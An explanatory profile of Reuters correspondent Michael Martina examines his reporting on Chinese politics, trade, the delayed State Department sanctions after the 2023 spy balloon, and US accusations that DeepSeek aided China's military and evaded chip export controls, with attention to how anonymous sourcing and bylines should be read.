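# Michael Martina of Reuters: reporting on China from Beijing and Washington

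## Michael Martina's career and how to read a Reuters byline

Michael Martina is a journalist for Reuters, the international news agency. He joined the agency in China around 2010 and covered politics, diplomacy and trade there. He later moved to Washington, where most of his stories have been about American policy towards China. His reporting there covers Taiwan, Congress, sanctions, human rights, and US efforts to keep advanced chips and artificial intelligence (AI) technology from the Chinese military and the companies that supply it.

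Technology is central to US policy on China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Biden administration put it at the centre of its strategy, using export controls, industrial policy and work with allies to protect the American lead in semiconductors and AI. Carnegie argues that the wider idea of competing with China while avoiding war has lasted into Donald Trump's second term with some adjustments. The resulting rules are public once issued, but much of what outsiders know about the measures officials prepared and then held back, or about what officials believe about a particular Chinese company, comes from reporters with sources in government. Examples include Martina's story on the measures Washington delayed after the 2023 spy-balloon incident and the June 2025 story in which a US official accused the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of aiding China's military.

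### From the Pacific Northwest to Beijing

The main source for Martina's early career is a staff memo by Tony Munroe, then the Reuters bureau chief for Greater China, reproduced in Talking Biz News' *Reuters announces promotions, additions to its China staff*. Munroe wrote that Martina studied journalism and China at university and started out as a staff photojournalist for a newspaper in the US Pacific Northwest, then went to graduate school in Seattle before joining Reuters in China. Munroe doesn't name the universities or the newspaper.

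This is a manager's congratulatory note, and some of the lines about Martina are clearly his own words. It seems good evidence for which jobs he held and in what order, but it is weaker on how much his work mattered, and that includes the remark that the Trump administration had cited his trade reporting to justify the trade war.

The surviving copy of Munroe's promotion memo has no date, but other notices place it between 17 August and 17 September 2018. It mentions a new deputy reporting to Carolyn Qu, who became editor of the Chinese-language service in an earlier Munroe memo that *Reuters makes changes to its China team* (Roush, 2018) dates to 13 July 2018. The promotion memo also has a higher post number on Talking Biz News (91922) than a memo on the agency's Asian leadership (91375), and *Reuters shuffles Asia news leaders* (The Baron, 2018) dates that reshuffle to 17 August. It must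 have been written before 17 September, because Munroe says in it that a new colleague "will start on Sept. 17". Munroe put Martina's arrival at Reuters eight years earlier, which gives 2010. The oldest byline on the *Michael Martina* page of the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, dated 13 January 2011, fits that.

Martina's new post was senior correspondent for "China P&G", where P&G stands for politics and general news. That team covers politics, diplomacy, society and breaking events, while other teams cover companies, markets and commodities. By 2018 Martina had covered foreign policy, earthquakes, protests, riots, bomb attacks and plane crashes, and had been especially busy with China's trade policy.

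In the same memo, Munroe announced that Josh Horwitz was joining from the news site Quartz to cover China's technology sector on the company news team in Shanghai. Martina could still have written about chips as a politics reporter. But if his years in Beijing prepared him to cover technology controls later, he more likely learned about them through trade policy than through daily coverage of Chinese technology firms.

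### The move to Washington

Martina moved from Beijing to Washington between September 2018, when Munroe's memo places him in Beijing, and the balloon reporting of 2023. Narrowing the date would require datelines or credit lines from 2019 to 2021. The two newspaper lists with the best run of his bylines don't cover those years, since the Mail & Guardian's stops in January 2014 and the Japanese one begins in April 2024. They therefore can't be used to determine whether he spent part of 2020 on the US election before taking up the China policy beat.

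From 2024 the picture is much clearer. The Japan Times' *Michael Martina* page has 20 stories from September 2024 to 24 June 2025, and an older copy of the page at The Japan Times adds six from April to August 2024. Of these 26, 20 mention China, Taiwan or Hong Kong in the headline or summary. Five deal with technology or research:

- Chinese and Hong Kong channels for chips bound for Russia (July 2024)
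- US government funding behind more than 1,000 patents for researchers based in China (August 2024)
- Georgia Tech's decision to end its partnerships in China (September 2024)
- the addition of Tencent and the battery maker CATL to a Pentagon list (January 2025)
- DeepSeek (June 2025)

The remaining six include stories on Israel's strikes on Iran, Tulsi Gabbard's nomination as intelligence chief, and the Yemen war plans that the White House shared with a journalist by mistake. A Tokyo newspaper chooses stories for its own readers, so the share of Asian stories is probably higher here than in Martina's work as a whole. Even so, this is the work of a reporter on US-China policy and national security who also helps with other large stories, and technology is one of several subjects covered.

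The DeepSeek story of 24 June 2025 is also the latest dated byline on the page. There is no firmly sourced byline or job title for 2026. Martina's last firmly sourced title is senior correspondent in Beijing. Roush (2026), in *Reuters names new roles for DC staffers*, reported Washington appointments on 24 February, several of them close to Martina's beat: Phil Stewart became lead national security correspondent, Humeyra Pamuk went to the White House team to cover foreign policy, and Andrea Shalal joined the foreign policy team to concentrate on Europe. Martina's absence from the list means little because the announcement covered only people who were changing jobs.

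### How Reuters credits a story

Reuters is a news agency that sells its reports to other news organisations, so many people read its stories on other outlets' sites. A full Reuters story opens with a byline, which names the reporter or reporters who wrote it, and a dateline, which gives a place and a date. It ends with a credit line, which lists who reported, wrote and edited the story, sometimes with their locations.

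The credit line at the end of a story can name many more people than the byline. A story from the 2020 presidential campaign, carried by the South African site Daily Maverick, has only David Shepardson's name at the top. The note at the bottom lists six people: Shepardson for the reporting, two colleagues for additional reporting, and three editors. Readers can't tell from either line who spoke to a given source. "Martina's story" is therefore often shorthand for a team's work, and when he shares a byline, nobody outside the newsroom can say which reporter found what.

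Outlets that republish Reuters stories sometimes drop the reporters' names. When Defense News carried a Reuters report on American arms sales to Taiwan in May 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays*, it kept the byline of Blanchard and Lee (2026). The Straits Times ran *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026) without a reporter's name, with a Washington dateline of 18 September and the word "REUTERS" at the end. That story reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Trump before a summit with Xi Jinping and asked, among other things, for redoubled efforts to keep American AI and chipmaking technology from China. The subject is on Martina's beat, but several Reuters reporters could have written the story, so there is no ground for attributing it to him.

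Co-authors are hard to count for the same reason. The Mail & Guardian page has five bylines from January 2011 to January 2014, three of them Martina's alone. He shared an April 2012 story on the escaped activist Chen Guangcheng with Chris Buckley, and a January 2014 story on the lunar new year with John Ruwitch and Ben Blanchard. Blanchard was the colleague Martina reported to at the time of the 2018 promotion, and is one of the two reporters on the Defense News story. No co-author appears twice, and five bylines are too few to call anyone a frequent partner. His Washington co-authors are even harder to count because the Japan Times page does not list co-authors, so identifying them requires checking the bylines and credit lines of individual stories.

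### Sources, denials and the reporter's voice

News agency reporters usually attribute a contested claim to a document or to a person, whether named or only described, and leave out their own opinion. The Straits Times story quotes Moolenaar calling Chinese support for Iran "tantamount to an act of war". That judgement is Moolenaar's, and the reporter vouches only that the letter contains it. Reading "Reuters reported that X" as "Reuters established X" is probably the most common mistake people make with this kind of journalism.

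The rule has limits. The same story includes the unsourced sentence "Any US shift on Taiwan would be highly controversial". Agencies write background like this in their own voice when they consider it generally accepted. Pieces labeled "analysis" contain more interpretation, and three of the 26 Japan Times stories have that label. Even these pieces usually attribute the interpretation to someone. For example, the summary of the April 2025 analysis of Trump's tariffs cites "analysts" as warning that the tariffs could undermine American strategy on China.

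An anonymous source is someone whose name the agency withholds from readers, though the reporter normally knows it. Readers get a description instead, and some descriptions are much more useful than others. "People familiar with Chinese efforts", in the Straits Times story, gives no number and little indication of which government or company the people work for. The November 2024 story on a planned visit to Hawaii by Taiwan's president rested on six sources briefed on the trip. That is far stronger, although six people who heard the same briefing are not six independent confirmations. Such details can become less clear when a story is republished. The Japan Times entry for the DeepSeek story, for example, has one US official in the headline and "officials" in the photo caption. An unnamed official may also have a motive for talking, such as building support for a tougher policy or warning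 a rival department, and readers can seldom check it.

Before publication, a reporter normally asks the people or governments accused for comment. Tencent and CATL called their addition to the Pentagon list a mistake. In April 2024, Martina covered a congressional committee's finding that China subsidised the fentanyl trade, which China denied. A statement that a company did not respond means that the reporter asked and had no answer by the time the story ran, not that the company admitted anything.

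An agency labels a story "Exclusive" to claim that it reported the story first. The label adds nothing to the evidence in the story. An exclusive from a single unnamed source may deserve more caution than an ordinary report, because no other newsroom has yet had the chance to confirm or contradict it. None of the 26 Japan Times headlines has the label, so that page cannot be used to identify Martina's exclusives.

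### Export controls, sanctions and the Entity List

Three easily confused policy tools recur in the Washington stories: export controls, the Entity List and sanctions. Export controls are US rules that forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. Many of them depend on the product, so an AI chip above a set level of performance needs a licence for China whoever the buyer is. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which the department often refuses. Sanctions are penalties on named people or organisations, such as frozen assets or refused visas, and need not involve goods. Two of Martina's stories from spring 2025 concern sanctions in this sense, one on six Chinese and Hong Kong officials and the other on Thai officials who had deported Uyghurs to China.

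The Pentagon list that includes Tencent and CATL is separate. It names firms that the Defense Department says work with China's military, and being on it does not in itself create a licence requirement for exports. A company on no list can still break export controls, for instance by getting restricted chips through an intermediary in a third country.

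## Reporting from Beijing on politics, diplomacy and trade

Martina's five stories in the Mail & Guardian show some of what a politics reporter in Beijing covered. In January 2011 he reported that China had said it would be "difficult" for its ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency to tour Iran's nuclear sites, as Tehran had proposed. In September 2013 he covered the former basketball star Dennis Rodman's return from a second visit to North Korea, where Rodman had met Kim Jong-un again but had not brought home a jailed American. In January 2014 he reported that people had set off fewer firecrackers for the lunar new year after official appeals about air pollution. The other two stories, both from April 2012, were on harder subjects.

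### Chen Guangcheng's escape

On 28 April 2012 Martina and Chris Buckley reported that Chen Guangcheng, a blind, self-taught lawyer, was under US protection in Beijing. Chen had exposed forced abortions and sterilisations in Shandong province and spent more than four years in prison. After his release in 2010, local officials confined him to his home. He slipped past his guards in April 2012, and supporters drove him to Beijing.

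They attributed this to a US-based rights group. Readers had good reason to treat the claim as provisional, because an advocacy group has an interest in publicising an escape like Chen's and neither government would yet say where he was. The claim turned out to be right, and on 2 May American officials confirmed that Chen had been staying at the US embassy.

The Mail & Guardian's headline described Chen as seeking refuge "in the US", whereas the story's summary described him only as under American protection in Beijing. Newspapers often write their own headlines for agency stories, so the wording may not have come from Reuters. Chen at first accepted an arrangement to stay in China and study, but he soon changed his mind and flew to New York on 19 May.

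### China and the two Sudans

The Sudan story, dated 22 April 2012, was about a problem for Chinese foreign policy. South Sudan had become independent in July 2011, taking about three-quarters of the old country's oil production, but the pipelines to the Red Sea ran through Sudan. The South stopped pumping in January 2012 in a dispute over transit fees, and by April the two countries were fighting over the Heglig oilfield on their border.

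China bought much of this oil, and its state companies had invested on both sides. It had long been close to the government in Khartoum but now also needed good relations with the new government in Juba, a situation the Mail & Guardian's summary calls "a foreign policy migraine". Openly backing either government would have put supplies and investments at risk, and would have been hard to reconcile with China's stated policy of not interfering in other countries' affairs.

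That phrase is interpretation, and the summary does not attribute it to any official or analyst. It was still a fair description. South Sudan's president, Salva Kiir, arrived in Beijing looking for support the day after the story appeared, and China's president, Hu Jintao, urged both sides to show restraint.

### Trade policy and the Section 301 investigation

By 2018, Martina was spending much of his time on trade, according to Munroe's memo. Covering trade in those years also meant covering a dispute about technology, because the main American complaint was that China forced foreign companies to hand over their know-how.

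In some industries, a foreign company could operate in China only through a joint venture with a Chinese partner, and it often needed official licences as well. American officials argued that Chinese authorities used these requirements to press companies into sharing technology. The Chinese government replied that no Chinese law required this and that companies had agreed to it voluntarily as part of ordinary business deals.

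This was difficult to settle from public documents. Officials could apply pressure in conversation and leave nothing in writing, while companies that complained openly risked losing business in China. Executives were more willing to describe what had happened if reporters didn't name them. Anonymity therefore made news reports useful to investigators, but it often kept outsiders from checking the accounts.

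Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, to investigate whether a foreign government's practices are unfair and harm American commerce. If the representative finds such practices, the United States can impose tariffs or other restrictions.

The China investigation covered technology transfer, intellectual property and innovation. According to the US Trade Representative's press release *President Trump Announces Strong Actions to Address China’s Unfair Trade* (2018), Robert Lighthizer opened it in August 2017 at Trump's direction, and Trump announced his response on 22 March 2018. The first tariffs based on the investigation took effect that July, and China retaliated with its own tariffs.

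Lighthizer's office published an update to its March report on 20 November. Lu (2018) reported in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the office used the update to accuse Beijing of continuing to support forced technology transfer, corporate espionage and cybercrime. Two days later Gao Feng, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, called the findings "unacceptable" and said the report was "disregarding the facts". He also urged Washington to stop making statements or moves that would damage trade ties.

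China later changed its rules on one of the disputed points with a foreign investment law, passed in March 2019, that barred officials from using administrative means to force technology transfers. The trade agreement that China and the United States signed in January 2020 included commitments on the same subject. Beijing did not accept that it had previously forced transfers.

### Whether the coverage helped justify the trade war

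The claim that the Trump administration cited Martina's coverage "as justification for the trade war" rests on Munroe's memo. Munroe named no story, official or government document, so it is unclear whether he meant a footnote in a report, a line in a speech or something more substantial.

The memo is older than the November update, so Munroe can't have been referring to that update. The timing fits the March report, a June 2018 White House report on Chinese "economic aggression", or any speech or testimony from the preceding months.

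The administration probably did cite at least one of Martina's stories, since Munroe ran the bureau and would have had little reason to invent a detail that colleagues could check. A citation doesn't show that the reporting influenced the decision to impose tariffs. Trump had called for tariffs on Chinese goods during the 2016 campaign, and any story Martina published after August 2017 came too late to prompt the investigation. Officials could still have used such a story to support conclusions they had reached for other reasons.

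A news story can be evidence of a practice without supporting a particular policy response. If a reporter writes that several executives described pressure to share technology with a Chinese partner, a government can cite the story to show that the practice exists. Whether tariffs are a sensible response depends on their cost, how China is likely to retaliate and what else Washington could do, so a reader could accept every fact in the story and still oppose the trade war.

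A government citation doesn't make a news story more reliable. Officials choose the reports that help their case, and they can quote an allegation while leaving out Beijing's denial a few paragraphs later. If an American official anonymously gives a reporter an account and the administration then cites the published story, the citation looks like independent support but adds no evidence.

Munroe wrote in the memo that the administration had cited Martina's work "for better or worse, he says". Martina's remark suggests that he had mixed feelings about how officials used his reporting, but it is too brief to reveal his view of the tariffs.

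## Reporting from Washington on delayed action against China

In Washington Martina has also worked on stories outside the China beat, usually with colleagues. In *Spy world vexed by Trump choice of Gabbard as US intelligence chief*, Spetalnick, Martina and Pamuk (2024) reported that current and former intelligence officials were uneasy about Trump's choice of Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman with little intelligence experience. When Israel struck Iran the following June, Balmer, Martina and Spetalnick (2025), in *Israel's attacks on Iran hint at bigger goal*, cited experts who thought Israel hoped to bring down Iran's government as well as set back its nuclear programme. Martina also covered Taiwan's plans to buy American weapons. VOA's *Taiwan considers multibillion-dollar arms purchase from US, sources say* republishes a February 2025 story that The Japan Times lists under his name.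 It relies on three unnamed sources, one of whom put the package at $7 billion to $10 billion. In May two US officials said they expected approvals in Trump's second term to exceed the $18.3 billion of his first. The credit line in ThePrint's *Trump 2.0 to ramp up weapon sales to Taiwan* (2025) shows that Martina reported that story with David Brunnstrom in Washington and Yimou Lee and Ben Blanchard in Taipei. The forecast has partly come true. Fortune's *State Department announces massive $10 billion arms sale to Taiwan, infuriating China* (2025) covered a package announced that December. A later Reuters story, The Standard's *New US weapons for Taiwan could be approved after Trump's China trip*, put second-term approvals above Biden's four-year total, but Reuters had counted only about $8.4 billion under Biden, well below Trump's first-term figure. DW reported that Trump was still undecided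 about further sales after his 2026 summit with Xi.

Of Martina's Washington stories, *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon* (Martina, 2023) has the best-documented consequences. Published on 11 May 2023, it reported that the State Department had held back planned measures against China to limit the damage to relations. The story is also easy to attribute, because the credit line lists two editors but names Martina as the only reporter.

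### The balloon, the calendar and China House

The US government identified a Chinese balloon over American territory on 28 January 2023. US officials said it could collect signals intelligence and was part of a surveillance programme that had targeted more than 40 countries. China said it was a civilian craft that had entered US airspace by accident. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing planned for early February, and the US military shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February.

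Some officials expected the incident to push the Biden administration to take measures it had already planned. These were on the "competitive actions" calendar, a classified and regularly updated list of steps it intended to take on China, including sanctions and export controls.

Much of the story concerns China House, formally the Office of China Coordination. The State Department had created it in December 2022 by reorganising its China desk, to sharpen policy in regions where China's growing influence challenged the United States. Rick Waters, the deputy assistant secretary for China and Taiwan, ran it. The four sources told Martina that the delays had damaged morale there and that as many as 40 per cent of posts had been vacant. Senior officials admitted the morale problem but blamed the reorganisation. Three months later, *State Dept picks veteran diplomat Lambert as top China policy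 official* (Pamuk and Martina, 2023) reported criticism that the office had added bureaucracy to an already complex process. The department replied that the office was one of its highest-functioning teams.

### Four sources and an email

Martina relied on internal emails and on four people with direct knowledge of US policy, who asked for anonymity because they feared repercussions. He quoted an email that Waters sent to staff on 6 February, two days after the balloon came down. In it, Waters passed on guidance from Blinken to "push non-balloon actions to the right", meaning to postpone them, so that staff could concentrate on a "symmetric and calibrated response". Waters added that they could return to the other measures in a few weeks.

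This is strong evidence that the department paused measures unrelated to the balloon and that the instruction came from its leadership, but it is weaker evidence for the rest of the story. Waters wrote in the email that the pause was needed to focus on the balloon, and he expected it to be short. The claims that the department was protecting its relationship with Beijing, and that many measures were still on hold in May, seem to come mainly from the four sources. All four were worried that the department was failing to stand up to China. Martina disclosed this, so readers can allow for it, but officials who favoured the policy might have described the same period quite differently.

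Two of the sources also said Waters told staff at a meeting in late March that the department would "move on" from the balloon. They said he was following guidance from Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, who was eager to reschedule Blinken's trip. A Chinese official told Reuters that a visit was more likely if Washington shelved the issue, and that China had asked the US not to release details of the FBI's investigation. The two American sources said the FBI report had originally been due in mid-April. The FBI declined to comment on any report, and the State Department said it had never discussed the matter with the FBI.

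The Chinese official's account makes the alleged motive more plausible because it suggests that Beijing linked the visit to American restraint. But Beijing asked for restraint over the balloon, and the official said nothing in the story about the two sets of measures that Martina's sources cared most about.

### What the department held back

The first set concerned Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The US government had put the company on the Entity List in 2019 but still licensed many sales to it. At a hearing in July 2023, the Republican congressman Warren Davidson said that during six months in 2020 and 2021 the government had denied less than 1 per cent of licences and approved more than $60 billion worth (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Achieving Peace Through Strength in the Indo-Pacific*, 2023).

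Martina's sources said the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had written rules to revoke Huawei-related licences, including those for less sensitive technology. Such changes go to the End-User Review Committee, made up of the State, Commerce, Defense and Energy departments. Defense and Energy were ready to back the rules in late February, but Sherman did not support them, the sources said, and the committee did not vote because the State Department opposed them. One State Department official said Sherman had not called Commerce to delay any Huawei action, but she could have opposed the rules without making that call.

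The committee's procedure makes it harder to tell who was responsible. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Countering China in the 118th Congress* (2024), only the Commerce bureau could decide when to hold a vote on a proposed change to the Entity List. If the Huawei rules fell under that procedure, the State Department could press Commerce to wait but could not keep the proposal off the agenda itself. The House committee backed a bill, H.R. 7151, that would let any of the four departments call a vote.

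The second set was sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. The intended targets included officials responsible for Xinjiang policy at the Communist Party's United Front Work Department. The US government says China is committing genocide in Xinjiang, and China denies all abuses.

Three of the sources said the State Department had first prepared and delayed these sanctions in October 2022. It delayed them again in mid-January 2023 because they would have fallen too close to Blinken's visit. Both delays came before the balloon appeared, so it can't have caused them, though it may have prolonged the postponement. The planned visit is a better explanation for the delay in January, and probably for the delay in the spring. Martina gave no reason for the October postponement.

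The Huawei rules may have a similar history. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at the July hearing that several Commerce officials had assured him about seven months earlier that the new licensing policy was done. That would have been around December 2022. The headline of Martina's story, which ties the delay to the balloon, is therefore somewhat misleading. The details in the story suggest that the department was already reluctant to act when a high-level meeting was near.

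### Whether the delay was a mistake

A senior State Department official told Martina that the department had coordinated "a record-setting number" of sanctions, export controls and other competitive actions, and that "sequencing is essential to maximize impact". Neither statement contradicts the sources, since an administration can set a record overall and still postpone particular measures, and sequencing means deciding which to delay. None of the officials quoted in the story disputed the email.

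There was also a reasonable case for waiting. Former diplomats and members of Congress from both parties had argued that Washington needed to keep talking to Beijing to avoid misunderstandings and manage crises. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee for the region, defended keeping lines of communication open even when the talks were not always productive. Daniel Kritenbrink, the department's top diplomat for East Asia, said allies found this reassuring. Waiting was not new either. Analysts cited in The Standard say American administrations have for decades timed arms approvals for Taiwan around sensitive meetings with Beijing.

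Martina's sources thought Washington had already tried this and failed, because the earlier policy of engagement had let China win concessions in exchange for high-level dialogues that often produced little. Craig Singleton, a China expert at the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, made a similar argument on the record. He called the decision well-intentioned but said it strengthened China's position.

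Whether the measures had to wait depends largely on whether Beijing would have refused to meet if they had gone ahead. On the day the story appeared, a reporter asked about it in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official* (2023). The official referred questions about particular sanctions to the State Department but said the administration did not see dialogue as something it obtained through concessions. After Blinken finally visited Beijing in June, the State Department spokesman Matthew Miller said that Chinese officials had complained "over and over" about American competitive actions. Miller was defending the department's record, and the complaints do show that the US had taken measures Beijing disliked. But China received Blinken despite those measures, which makes it less obvious that the ones on Huawei and Xinjiang had to be delayed.

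### McCaul's letters and the subpoena

McCaul wrote to Blinken on 19 May, eight days after the story. The letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), names Martina in its first footnote and quotes his reporting at length. McCaul gave Blinken until 2 June to provide every version of the calendar since 1 October 2022, along with officials' communications and staffing records for China House. Axios' *McCaul demands answers from Blinken on China sanctions* credited Reuters with first reporting the pause.

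McCaul already knew of the issue before the Reuters report, which he wrote was "consistent with information received by the Committee in recent months". At a hearing on 28 February, ten weeks before Martina's story, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kritenbrink whether the department had delayed Uyghur sanctions and whether Sherman had requested a delay. Kritenbrink would not answer yes or no. Members also asked about the delay to the Huawei licensing policy. Alan Estevez, who headed the Commerce bureau, said the policy was still "under assessment".

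The department produced nothing by the deadline. In a follow-up letter of 13 June, also released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), McCaul narrowed the request to the calendars and gave Blinken three more days. He then issued a subpoena, which was delivered on 11 July. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Subpoenas State for Key China-Related Documents* (2023) says the department had to comply by 17 July. Miller complained that the department had been negotiating over the documents when the committee "short-circuited this process", according to AP's *Did US deviate from usual sanctions after China balloon incursion?*.

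At the hearing on 18 July, McCaul said that the department's reply, which had arrived the night before, was "insufficient" and left the department in violation of the subpoena. He was also unhappy that someone had leaked to Reuters what Congress could not get. Kritenbrink answered that it was "absolutely not true" that the department was holding back. He listed sanctions on four Chinese officials and restrictions on dozens of Chinese entities, but gave no dates to show what the department had done since February. Asked whether it had delayed the Huawei controls, he said it had not, but added that he could not comment on the review committee's current work. His testimony is the most direct official contradiction of Martina's story. It is some evidence against the story's claims about Huawei, which rely on anonymous accounts, but it does not explain Waters's instruction to postpone other measures.

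It is unclear whether McCaul ever saw the China calendars. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Statement on HFAC Accomplishments in 118th Congress* (2024) cites more than 20,000 pages of subpoenaed documents about the withdrawal from Afghanistan but does not mention the calendars. The department could have shown members a classified document in private.

*US State Department's top China policy official to step down* (Martina and Pamuk, 2023) reported that Sherman had announced on 12 May, the day after the investigation appeared, that she would retire, and that Waters had told staff on 24 May that he would leave his post. The article did not say that the investigation had caused either departure, and the timing alone is poor evidence that it did.

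### What happened to the Huawei licences

The government did act on Huawei a year later, on 7 May 2024, when the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell the company chips for laptops and handsets. Alper, Potkin and Shepardson (2024) reported the decision for Reuters in *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei*, as did Hawkins and Wasson (2024) for Bloomberg in *Huawei's licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked*. Clarke (2024) noted in *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei* that both chipmakers had confirmed the decision in securities filings.

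The 2024 revocations make it more believable that officials had considered such a step in 2023, but the two measures may not be the same. Martina's sources described written rules covering Huawei licences generally, whereas Commerce said in 2024 only that it had revoked some licences. More recent pressure had also come from Republican lawmakers, who objected in April 2024 when Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor. No public evidence links the revocations to the balloon story.

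The outcome for the Uyghur sanctions is harder to trace. In December 2023, the Treasury Department sanctioned two Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, but outsiders can't tell without the calendar whether those two were on the postponed list.

### What the story added

The email was probably the most valuable part of Martina's story. In February Kritenbrink could decline to say whether there had been a delay, and members had little they could put to him in public. After 11 May they had a dated instruction in Waters's own words and an account of how the Huawei rules had stalled, including which departments were ready to approve them. McCaul could cite both without revealing who had been talking to his committee.

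McCaul's statement that the story matched what he already knew may not be fully independent confirmation. His committee evidently had information of its own, because in his letter he asked for the records of officials whom Martina never named and for papers from a technology group at the National Security Council. But some of that information could have come from the same people who spoke to Martina.

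The story seems to have had little effect on policy. Blinken went to Beijing less than six weeks after it appeared, and Intel and Qualcomm kept their Huawei licences for almost another year.

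## Reporting on technology, DeepSeek and chip export controls

Several of Martina's technology stories from 2024 and early 2025 are about organisations whose ordinary dealings with China Washington had come to see as a security risk. In September 2024 he reported that Georgia Tech, an engineering university in Atlanta, would end its partnerships in China. According to The Japan Times, members of Congress had written to the university in May asking about its work with Tianjin University on advanced semiconductors. The Commerce Department had put Tianjin University on the Entity List in 2020, but US export rules largely exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish, so a professor could work with a listed university on a new kind of chip without breaking the rules. American agencies and lawmakers feared that Beijing was using this openness to get around export controls.

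Export controls also don't stop American funds from investing in Chinese AI companies. In October 2024 the Treasury Department issued rules that ban some American investments in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum computing, and require investors to report others. The Japan Times lists no story by Martina on those rules, so it is uncertain whether he covered them.

The January 2025 story on Tencent and CATL most closely resembles the later one on DeepSeek, because both depend on an official claim that a Chinese company helps the military. But the Pentagon makes its claim in a public list, which companies can challenge in court. The phone maker Xiaomi did so in 2021 and was removed from an earlier version of the list. DeepSeek's accuser was anonymous and published no evidence, so the company had much less to contest.

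### The DeepSeek story and its main source

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 by claiming that its reasoning models matched or beat leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Its best-known cost figure, $5.58 million, covers the computing for the final training of its V3 model. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek multiplied about 2.79 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, leaving out earlier research and experiments.

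Washington cared a great deal about which chips the company had used. If DeepSeek had built its models with the weaker chips that Nvidia could legally sell it, export controls had done less to hold China back than their supporters hoped. If it had used banned chips, the controls were being evaded.

On 23 June 2025 Reuters (2025) published what it described as a previously unreported US government assessment of DeepSeek. The Bangkok Post ran the story the next day as *DeepSeek aids China's military, evades export ban*, with the byline Martina and Nellis (2025). Stephen Nellis is a technology reporter who also covers Nvidia.

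The main accusations all come from a Reuters interview with one senior State Department official, who asked for anonymity to discuss government information. The full text, available on NDTV as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, includes no intelligence report or other document showing how the government reached its conclusions.

### Military work and user data

The official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided and will likely continue to provide support" to Chinese military and intelligence operations, and that this went beyond access to the company's open-source models. This matters because anyone can download those models, so the People's Liberation Army (PLA) could use them without DeepSeek's help. But the story includes no example of an operation that DeepSeek supported. It also includes no reply from DeepSeek on this point, and China's foreign and commerce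 ministries did not respond to Reuters.

The official's most specific claim was that DeepSeek appears more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and organisations connected to the defence industry. The official also said the company had supplied technology services to PLA research institutes. Reuters was unable to check the procurement records. Even if the count is right, it seems weak evidence of willing support, because a military institute that wants a computer to run DeepSeek's free model might well name the model in its tender and buy the computer from another supplier. Contracts with DeepSeek as the seller would be much stronger evidence, but the official gave no figure for those.

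The official also said that DeepSeek shares user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. Reuters noted that Chinese law requires companies operating in China to give the government data on request. It also noted that American lawmakers, citing DeepSeek's privacy statement, had said that American users' data reached China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. These facts make the accusation plausible, but they don't show that DeepSeek had given the government any data. The company did not answer questions about its privacy practices.

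### Which chips DeepSeek had

The official said DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, the Nvidia chips that Washington had barred from China since 2022. Three people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s it had obtained after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, had cited in a CNBC interview in January. Reuters could not verify how many DeepSeek had.

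An Nvidia spokesman disagreed, saying the company's review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Nvidia had designed the H800 for China and could sell it there until Washington restricted it in 2023.

The official and the three sources could all be right, since several thousand chips would be a large volume for a start-up and still far below 50,000. Nvidia's statement is harder to reconcile with their accounts. It was about what DeepSeek used, so it might not rule out H100s that DeepSeek owned but had not used for the models Nvidia reviewed. Nvidia knows its own sales well but may not know what a reseller in another country did with the chips. It also had a commercial interest in the answer, because evidence of large-scale smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its business.

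The H100 claim is therefore better supported than anything else the official said. But Reuters did not indicate where the three people worked, and they may have relied on the same government information as the official.

### Seeking to evade controls, evading them and renting chips

The official said DeepSeek had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls", but declined to say whether it had succeeded. A shell company has little or no business of its own, and a buyer can order chips through one to hide where they are going. The official gave no further details about the companies, and DeepSeek did not respond to questions about them or about its chips.

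This refusal is hard to reconcile with the claim about H100s. Large volumes of a chip banned since 2022 could hardly have reached China without somebody breaking the rules. But the person who broke them could have been a smuggler who sold the chips to DeepSeek inside China, in which case DeepSeek's shell companies may not have been involved.

The official also said DeepSeek was trying to use American chips remotely, in Southeast Asian data centres. A Chinese company that rents computing in Malaysia, for example, sends its data and code there over the internet, trains its model on the chips, and downloads the result, so the chips never enter China. According to Reuters, this was legal in June 2025 unless the Chinese company was on a US trade blacklist or the chip exporter knew that the company was using the chips to help develop weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek was not on a blacklist,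 and the official did not mention weapons of mass destruction, so by Reuters's account of the law DeepSeek could rent the chips.

Reuters also mentioned two investigations in the region. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February, in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Malaysia was looking into an unnamed Chinese company that might be training language models on Nvidia servers there. These investigations make the official's account more believable, but in the story, neither government had accused DeepSeek of anything.

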